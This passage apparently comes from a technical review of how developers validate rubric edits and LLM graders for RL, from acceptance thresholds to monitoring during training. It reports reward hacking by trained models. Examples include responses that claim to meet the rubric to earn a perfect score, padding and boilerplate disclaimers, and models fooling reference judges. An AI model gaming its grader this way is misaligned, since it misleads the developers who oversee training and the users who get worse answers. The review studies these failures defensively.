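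The two results are compatible. Dropping a disputed criterion removes verdicts that are often wrong without anyone having to decide what the criterion means, whereas a rewrite commits the graders to one reading. But the filter is imprecise. On JudgmentBench, a criterion's score had a correlation of only 0.127 with its agreement with people. The graders passed 56% to 63% of cases while people passed 47%, and filtering did not fully remove this difference. The filter also needs at least three graders, and on one set of financial tasks it kept only 286 of 624 criteria. Developers who have just edited the doctor criterion can't drop it without losing the requirement they wanted to add.

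*PReMISE* uses people's choices between pairs of responses, a kind of human judgment that many developers already have. One of its repairs keeps only the criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher. This raised the graders' accuracy at predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%.

Its other repair rewrites criteria that a response can satisfy while defeating their purpose. An attacker model writes such responses, and a separate model checks whether the high-scoring ones really are exploits. A rewrite replaces the old criterion only if it makes successful exploits rarer and lowers agreement among graders by no more than a preset amount. When the researchers allowed no loss of agreement on the development data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, but agreement on the main audit also fell, from 0.531 to 0.519.

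The same study gives another reason not to accept edits based on agreement alone. Among the rubrics it audited, those from one method had higher agreement among graders than those from another (0.56 versus 0.32), but attacks on the first method's rubrics also succeeded more often (52% versus 30%).

Old preferences are of limited help in judging an edit that adds a requirement. The people who chose between two answers about a cough were not asked to consider timing, and they may have preferred the more reassuring answer to the one that advised seeing a doctor this week. The researchers exclude rubrics, such as safety rules, whose aims should override preferences.

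### Changing the rubric and changing the grader

Asgari and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on accepting edits. They planted two problems in each of 12 simulated cloud systems and wrote correct and flawed security reports about them, so they knew the right verdict on every report. The table shows the share of correct reports that a Claude Sonnet 5.5 grader passed.

| Rubric | As a checklist | As one paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
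|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Both rubrics caught every flawed report in every format. Replacing Sonnet with the smaller Haiku or the larger Opus made little difference. The hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, and the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%.

With Sonnet as the grader, the range ran from 2% with the first eight model-written checks to 100% with no checks and only a request for an overall verdict. Removing the checks doesn't solve the problem, because Sonnet then also passed every report that missed a planted problem.

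The model-written checks were strict because they required things that the task had not asked for, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access. If a report must pass all ten checks, and each check independently fails 5% of correct reports, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct reports will pass. Allowing one failed check raised the pass rate on another model-written checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%. In a weighted rubric like the one for coughs, an unneeded criterion lowers a good response's score by only that criterion's weight, but it still rewards the model for adding unwanted content.

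The choice of grader mattered when the rubric was vague. The researchers also had graders rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and passed only reports with top marks. Under this rule, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

The format mattered on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries that people have checked for invented claims. Ten model-written checks passed 41.2% of the responses that people had judged faithful, and the same checks written as a paragraph passed 75.0%. So the finding that content matters most applies best to specific checks on a well-defined task.

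### When a model reviews the rubric

Asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a rubric can make the rubric reject correct reports. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models revise hand-written checks this way for four rounds. The original checks passed 97.2% of correct reports in the enlarged test set. The revised checks passed 5.6% and 11.1% in two runs with Opus, 5.6% with Haiku, and 63.9% with Sonnet. Most of the additions required advice on fixing the problems.

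Self-review also undid improvements from human-style labels. As described earlier, 36 labeled reports largely repaired a checklist whose main fault the model's own tests had missed. From the labels, the reviser learned that advice on fixes was optional, and it added an open-ended check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. To test that check, the researchers added to each system one extra weakness that the rubric's writer had never seen. The repaired checklist caught all 12 reports that left it out.

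Opus then deleted the open-ended check from nearly every checklist, labeling it "vague". The share of these omissions that the rubric caught fell to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a closed list of expected weaknesses, which also lowered the share to 25.0%. Haiku wrote the expected answer into several checks, and the share fell to 66.7%.

The results on human labels were similar. On RAGTruth, revising the rubric with 48 labeled responses raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. One round of self-review brought it back down to 46.4%.

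On the security task, self-review was safe only when the model could delete or merge checks but not add or tighten them. This restricted self-review was not safe on SummEdits, a set of summaries that people have checked for consistency with their source. There, merging produced longer checks and reduced the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 70.6%.

A model asked to tighten the doctor criterion might well add "and lists the warning signs to watch for". The edited criterion would fail answers that the authors meant to pass. A doctor reviewing the change might not object, because the addition is good medical advice, and a test that the same model wrote would probably not reveal the problem.

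### Credit and blame for each check

To see which checks are useful, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed. This split is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among the members of a group. The shares are equal because, if the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict changes from pass to fail at the first check the report fails, and each of the checks it fails is equally likely to be added first.

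A check gets *credit* when it helps to fail a flawed response and *blame* when it helps to fail a correct one. If it is the only check that fails a flawed response, it has a *unique catch*. The table adapts the researchers' example to a cough rubric with four checks, and a response must pass all four.

| Response | Expert verdict on the whole response | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | timing | timing: 1 credit, a unique catch |
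| 2 | fail | timing, cause | ½ credit each |
| 3 | fail | cause, symptoms, home remedy | ⅓ credit each |
| 4 | pass | home remedy | home remedy: 1 blame |
| 5 | pass | none | none |

The timing check has 1½ credits and is necessary because response 1 would wrongly pass without it. The home-remedy check has a third of a credit and a full unit of blame. Deleting it would let response 4 pass, as it should, and the other two checks would still catch response 3. Developers could also delete either the cause check or the symptoms check without changing any verdict. But if they deleted both, only the home-remedy check would catch response 3, so they have to recalculate the shares after each change.

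A check with no credit may still be useful, because the labeled responses may not include the flaw it guards against. In the security experiments, the revising models deleted 186 checks across all self-review runs. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame. The models also kept or added checks that failed correct reports.

The calculation needs only one expert verdict per response, but it applies only to rubrics in which a single failed check fails the whole response. In a weighted sum, each failed criterion subtracts exactly its own weight, so there is no shared outcome to divide among the failed criteria. To find out whether a weighted criterion wrongly subtracted points, developers need expert labels on that criterion.

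### Four rules for accepting a revision

Asgari and colleagues then compared four rules for deciding which of a model's revisions to accept.

| Rule | What it accepts | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | A whole revision, if it does almost no damage on a set of labeled reports | It missed damage outside those reports |
| Provenance | No changes to checks that came from people or labels; new checks if they fail no more than half of all reports | It let in new checks that failed a minority of correct reports |
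| Credit and blame | Deletions that lose no unique catch, additions with no blame, and rewrites that cause neither problem | It allowed the deletion of a check whose flaw was rare in the labeled data |
| Both of the previous two | Changes that satisfy the provenance rule and the credit-and-blame rule | It treated one heavily rewritten check as a new one |

Programmers use regression tests to check that a change to their code hasn't broken anything that used to work. Here, the test rejected a revised rubric if it failed two or more additional correct reports, passed two or more additional flawed ones, or missed an unplanned omission that the rubric had caught before. The researchers ran the test on 36 reports from four of the systems and measured the results on the other eight systems. In nine of ten series of revisions, the test rejected every revision, so the original rubric stayed in place.

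In the tenth, Sonnet had revised the hand-written checks. Its first two rounds of changes were accepted under the rule because they altered no verdict on the 36 test reports, which covered four systems. On the other eight systems, the number of correct reports that passed fell from 23 of 24 (95.8%) to 17 (70.8%). Each system had its own checklist, so the test reports could not test the checks that Sonnet had rewritten for those eight.

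The doctor criterion has the same wording for every complaint, but a test set made up entirely of coughs could not show how the grader applies "says how soon" to chest pain or a rash. When an edit is supposed to change some verdicts, it is also a bad sign if none change. The stale grader, which ignores the edit, would pass any regression test that used only must-hold cases. If the developers kept the old labels on must-change cases, a grader that applied the edit perfectly would appear to make a new error on every one.

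The other rules failed in different ways. The provenance rule kept the open-ended check, but in one series it let in new checks that lowered the pass rate for correct reports to 83.3%. The credit-and-blame rule was good at keeping out excessive requirements, but the rubric's catch rate for unplanned omissions fell to between 25% and 50%. To keep the test fair, the researchers ignored a report's own label when choosing the rubric to grade it. Each system had only one report with an unplanned omission, so without that label the open-ended check seemed to catch nothing that the other checks missed. The researchers recommend keeping at least two labeled examples of each rare flaw.

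The combined rule kept nine of the ten series within 5 points of where they started. In the tenth, the pass rate for correct reports fell from 75.0% to 58.3% because Sonnet had reworded the open-ended check so heavily that the software did not recognize it as protected. On RAGTruth, the combined rule kept the pass rate for faithful responses at 71.4%, compared with 48.2% when every revision was accepted. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half the loss.

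Protecting old checks also blocks improvements. In one RAGTruth series, with the credit-and-blame rule alone, the pass rate rose from 71.4% to 85.7% and the rubric caught more hallucinations. With the protection added, neither improved. Applied strictly, the provenance rule would also forbid the edit to the doctor criterion, since a person wrote the old version. Allowing that edit would require removing the protection from that criterion while keeping it on the others.

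These experiments have limits that matter for anyone who copies the rules. The main task is synthetic, and the same researchers planted the flaws, created the hand-written rubric and defined the correct verdicts. The two datasets with human labels cover only consistency and faithfulness. Each comparison on the security task uses 24 to 36 correct reports, so differences of a few points are noise, but a fall from 97% to 6% is too large to be noise.

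All the graders, rubric writers and revisers were Claude models, so the experiments show only that changing the grader hardly matters within one model family. This may not hold across families, since Tai and Li's audit found a clarification that helped one company's model and hurt another's.

The researchers also tested the rules by recombining verdicts they had already collected, which assumes that the verdict on one criterion does not depend on the others in the prompt. When they regraded some of the resulting rubrics from scratch, the results differed by no more than 4.2 points. Criteria can affect each other's verdicts by more than that when a grader reads many at once, so developers should grade the final rubric in full before they accept it.

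### Setting thresholds in advance

A rule for accepting edits needs numerical thresholds, and developers who choose them after seeing the results can justify almost any edit. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed thresholds for rubrics that grade students' essays and short answers. For each edit, it measures the share of targeted errors that the edit corrects and the share of previously correct decisions that it makes wrong. An edit that corrects 6 of 20 targeted errors and spoils 2 of 80 correct decisions scores 30% and 2.5%. Net accuracy would combine the two, so it could rise even when an edit spoils many correct decisions, as long as the edit corrects more errors than it introduces.

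One proposed rule accepts an edit only if the evidence shows, with a preset level of confidence, that it corrects at least 80% of the targeted errors and turns at most 8% of correct decisions into errors. An edit that corrected 16 of 20 targeted errors and spoiled 8 of 100 correct decisions would not qualify, because with one-sided 95% bounds the true rates could be as low as 60% and as high as 14%. Each round of editing uses new labeled answers. If there are too few to meet a threshold even with a perfect score, the rule marks the edit "unsupported". The old rubric stays in place if an edit is unsupported or rejected.

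Pu and colleagues compared this rule with two looser ones on student essays, with gpt-5-mini as the grader.

| Basis for accepting an edit | Agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) | Correct decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| A model's prediction of the edit's effect | 0.412 | 14.2% |
| Measured rates | 0.460 | 7.8% |
| Confidence bounds on the measured rates | 0.451 | 3.2% |

The strict rule reduced agreement slightly and cut the damage by more than half. Relying on a model's prediction was worse on both measures. But the strict rule is hard to satisfy: the edits that the system chose to test corrected 16.2% of the targeted errors on average, so at most about a fifth of them can have reached the required 80%. A developer who mainly wants gradual improvement might reasonably require fewer corrections and keep the limit on damage.

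### A decision procedure for the doctor criterion

The edit to the doctor criterion makes one specific change, so its thresholds can be demanding. Before anyone runs the grader on the held-out responses, the authors write down what the edit should do and how to treat boundary cases such as "see a doctor soon". They also fix the size of each test group and the number of errors they will tolerate. One reasonable set of limits would be:

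| Held-out responses | Number | Accept if the grader gets wrong | True error rate this rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-change: pass under the old wording, fail under the new | 124 | at most 2 | 5% or more |
| Must-hold: pass under both | 150 | at most 6 | 8% or more |
| Must-hold: fail under both | 60 | at most 1 | 8% or more |

The first group detects a grader that does not apply the edit, and the second detects one that has become too strict. The must-change limit is tighter because the edit was made for those cases. All three groups should include complaints other than coughs and use labels that experts have adjudicated.

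The grader has to pass all three tests, so a grader whose true error rate reaches any of the limits has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. Good graders will sometimes fail as well. A grader with true error rates of 1%, 2% and 1% passes all three tests only about three times in four. Developers who want to reject fewer good graders can label more cases before the test and allow proportionally more errors.

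Verdicts on the criteria that nobody edited should also change no more often than they do when the doctor criterion is merely reworded.

If the results meet every limit, the developers accept the specific combination of grader and rubric they tested. They should store it under one version number that covers the exact model, the complete prompt with its criterion names and examples, the reasoning and sampling settings, and the software that sends the prompt and turns verdicts into a reward. Changing any of these creates a new version, which needs its own test.

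The software belongs on that list because it can change what a grader returns. Han and Kim specified an output format for one of Google's models and sent the requests in two ways. All 20 outputs followed the format when they sent the requests individually, but none did when they sent the same requests through Google's batch service, although the setting had the same name. Their simplest test, which asked only for a score, did not reveal the fault.

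The expert labels need version numbers too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, has a good protocol for this. If the researchers revise a scoring rule, experts must relabel the affected sample before the final report. The researchers also keep the original labels to test future graders on the same cases.

If the grader exceeds a limit, the developers reject the edit and keep training with the old rubric and the grader version they tested with it. They can then read the errors, work out whether the rubric's wording, the labels or the grader caused them, and test a revised version on new held-out cases. If they have only 20 must-change cases, even a perfect score is not enough evidence to accept the edit, so they need to find or write more cases before deciding.

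Going back to the old rubric works only if the old grader model is still available. If the provider has withdrawn it, the old rubric with a new model is also an untested combination, and the developers should test it against the old labels they kept.

The old rubric isn't always the safer choice. Keeping a criterion that rewards telling users to see a doctor about a cough does little harm for another week. But if the developers edited a criterion because it rewarded dangerous advice, keeping it would continue to teach the model to give that advice. They could instead set the criterion's weight to zero until a new wording passes validation, though the model would learn nothing about that requirement in the meantime.

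## Checking the grader again once training has begun

Tests run before training use the responses the model gives at that point. Training then shifts the model toward responses the grader passes. A type of response that the grader wrongly passes can therefore be too rare to matter in the test but later become the model's usual answer, even though the grader hasn't changed.

### How a rare error spreads

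Suppose the grader's only error in applying the new doctor criterion is that it accepts "see a doctor soon", which is supposed to fail. Before training, 30% of responses name a time, 1% say "soon", and 69% advise a visit without saying when. The last two groups are must-change cases, and the grader gets 1 in 70 of them wrong. If a test allows up to 2 errors in 124 such cases, the grader would pass about three times in four.

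"This week" and "soon" earn the same reward, so training makes both more common. The table shows two possible results once 93% of responses pass.

| | Before training | Both spread equally | "Soon" spreads faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a time | 30% | 90% | 40% |
| Says "soon" | 1% | 3% | 53% |
| Gives no timing | 69% | 7% | 7% |
| Grader's pass rate | 31% | 93% | 93% |
| Experts' pass rate | 30% | 90% | 40% |
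| False-pass rate | 1.4% | 30% | 88% |
| Share of the grader's passes that are wrong | 3% | 3% | 57% |

During training, "soon" may well spread faster than specific times because it fits every complaint, whereas a time that is right for a cough is wrong for chest pain. The grader's pass rate is 93% either way, so the change would not show up in the reward.

The false-pass rate rises even when both phrases spread equally, because training removes most of the responses that the grader correctly fails. Developers should therefore also track the share of the grader's passes that are wrong, which rises only in the last column.

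### Reward that rises while quality falls

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises bias while true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can observe true quality directly, so most experiments use a stronger grader in its place.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 prompts and examined the criteria that the grader had newly begun to pass. They counted a new pass as wrong if three frontier models all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong passes rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75%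 in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed the same pattern. With the weaker grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, it reached 0.316.

In 36% of the wrong passes, the grader marked a compound criterion as met when it was only partly satisfied. The mix of error types barely changed during training, so near-miss examples that developers write before training should remain relevant during it.

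*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. The researchers graded an 8-billion-parameter model every 20 steps with both GPT-4o-mini, its training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On difficult HealthBench questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A fixed bias in either grader could explain a constant gap but not scores that move in opposite directions. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's own errors might have changed as the responses changed.

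A stronger grader is not a complete safeguard. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training graders, describes an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the reference judge too. Their responses won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

Training can also produce kinds of responses that are rare in every earlier test set. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on example answers written to satisfy a rubric, then used the rubric as a reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's science responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One response got a perfect score and included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. When the researchers regraded the flagged responses using the same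 grader with an instruction not to credit such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A response about a cough could similarly include a promise to explain how soon to see a doctor but no explanation.

### Correct verdicts on worse answers

Sometimes the grader applies each criterion correctly and the answers still get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics that add up separate criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria kept out of training. The trained model wrote four times as much, and in one emergency it didn't mention calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters into the answer. That answer would still meet a criterion that only requires it to say to call 911.

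The researchers blame adding up the criteria scores, which lets a response make up for a missed decision with easy extras. When they grouped the same criteria and required a response to meet every criterion in a group, the second score rose to 34.9. Shortening the responses by 42% raised it only to 27.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this scoring, not clinicians. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, slightly below the physicians' average of 0.65.

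Grader errors increased in the same experiment. Before training, a model from the training grader's family passed responses that DeepSeek failed on about a quarter of the physician-written criteria. That share rose to nearly half after training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found a similar reversal in medicine, even with its stronger grader. Frontier models that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while those that didn't see it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Responses met 60.4% of the criteria for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, up from 25.6%. The researchers attribute the reversal to missing penalties, since about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, experts need to compare whole responses as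 well as check verdicts on the edited criterion.

### Rubrics that change during training

Some researchers conclude that the rubric should change along with the model. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rubric that rewards a chemistry answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets a full score, and the people who write the rubric can't anticipate every such addition.

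In one method, a model compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt, each with one response from the model in training and one from an earlier version. The comparing model writes criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover, and about eight new criteria per prompt count toward the next update. The researchers report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. They also prove that the gap between the actual training update and the ideal one has an upper limit proportional to the weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes the grader's verdicts are correct, so it doesn't cover a new criterion that the grader misapplies. People wrote the starting rubrics, but the algorithm includes no human review of the additions.

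Other methods also update the grader during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, generated new penalties when the model began answering in Python code, and the behavior became less common. *RARE* (2026), a method for open-ended writing such as video scripts, revises the rubric when every response to a prompt already meets a criterion, because GRPO learns from differences in scores between responses. To test a revision, the researchers trained two copies of the same saved model for 20 steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The new rubric led to better scripts in all three comparisons. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the evaluator alongside the model and uses physician-written rubrics as a fixed baseline for comparison.

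Experts can't review criteria at this pace. With 64 prompts per step, the method of Rezaei and colleagues would produce about 500 new criteria before the next update. The additions also dilute the criteria that experts have checked. In the cough rubric, the doctor criterion is worth 5 of the 10 points. If a model adds eight criteria worth 3 points each, the doctor criterion's share falls from 50% to 15%, and unreviewed criteria make up 71% of the total points.

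Developers could test the process instead of each criterion. They would draw perhaps 100 new criteria from across the run, ask the rubric's authors whether each fits their intent, and have experts label a few responses under each. They could also limit revisions to a few scheduled points and hold each revision until it passes the usual tests. Some evidence suggests that human review of the text is worth the delay. *ClinAlign* (2026), a study of model training in medicine, found that doctor-verified rubrics worked better than automatically drafted ones and reduced the exploitation of vague criteria.

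Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric's wording unchanged, so the expert labels remain valid. At each training step it randomly removes some of the criteria from the reward, so no single shortcut raises the reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, Claude scored the 8-billion-parameter model 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science late in training.

### A schedule for fresh labels

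The first check should come early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physician-written criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps in a set of repeat runs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers planted eight biases in graders, models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A reasonable plan is to collect expert labels before training, at step 50, and every 100 steps after that, though steps in different runs aren't strictly comparable.

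Signals that take less work to collect can prompt extra checks between these dates. A stronger grader can score a fixed set of prompts about every 20 steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a signal that needs no second grader. The model writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' score peaked.

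At each check, developers generate one new response to each of, say, 1,000 prompts kept out of training. They should label high-reward responses more heavily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace over-optimization to reward errors among the best-scoring responses, which are also the ones that training reinforces. Suppose experts label 100 of the 250 responses with the highest rewards and 75 of the other 750:

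| Group | False passes | Correct fails | Correct passes | Each label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2.5 responses |
| All others | 15 | 20 | 40 | 10 responses |

The raw false-pass rate is 55 of 75, or 73%. Weighting gives 250 false passes and 200 correct fails, a rate of 56%. Only the weighted rate is comparable with the rate from before training. Both of these rates need confidence intervals because there are so few labels.

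Experts shouldn't know which checkpoint a response came from. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used good blinding to validate a judge of harmful behavior. Three raters scored 150 responses from 11 models without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge's agreement with the raters was 0.786, close to the 0.807 among the raters, although the raters were the paper's own authors. When the grader uses a rubric, each batch should also include some responses from before training, to reveal any shift in the experts' standards.

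The grader should also be rerun on the old responses. If its verdicts on those are stable but it makes more errors on the new ones, the responses have changed. If its verdicts on the old responses have changed by more than run-to-run noise, something in the grader or its software has changed. Version records make such a change easier to find, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends them.

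When the labels expose a phrase like "soon", developers add new examples of it to the must-change cases, correct the wording or the grader, and validate that correction as a new edit. They should usually also return to a checkpoint from before the phrase became common. If only 1% of responses still name a time, about 92% of groups of eight (0.99⁸) contain no response that does. In those groups, a corrected grader would fail all eight responses on the doctor criterion, so that criterion would give GRPO no signal for favoring one over another.

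### What developers report

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes training a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. After about step 120, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers chose the checkpoint from step 100. They used experts only at the end, when 25 of them spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their judgments.

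The researchers ran this study only once because of its cost. They say that developers of a frontier model would also need human experts during development, because no stronger model exists to replace them. Even where stronger models exist, they are a rough substitute. A panel of them agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.297. Cost is less of an obstacle when the criterion is narrow. Each comparison of research plans took up to 45 minutes, but an expert can probably check in about a minute whether an answer gives a time, so 175 labels would take around three hours.

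Two Scale AI studies also don't show how experts would have judged the responses that training produced. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses about 3,200 expert labels in each of two fields, medicine and science, to validate the frontier models, but the labeled responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the models in training. Yang and colleagues collected no data from human subjects.

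*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used expert-written criteria as rewards and reports monitoring training runs for responses that met the criteria in words but lacked substance, and for responses that exploited the grader's known biases.

The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system, describes a routine closer to the schedule above. At each major version update, experts label recent outputs, and the developers compare the model judge's verdicts with those labels. If the judge has become substantially worse, they retrain it on the new labels. Checking at version updates may be frequent enough for this judge, which selects data and monitors quality, but it would be too infrequent for a training run in which a model can start exploiting its grader within 100 steps.
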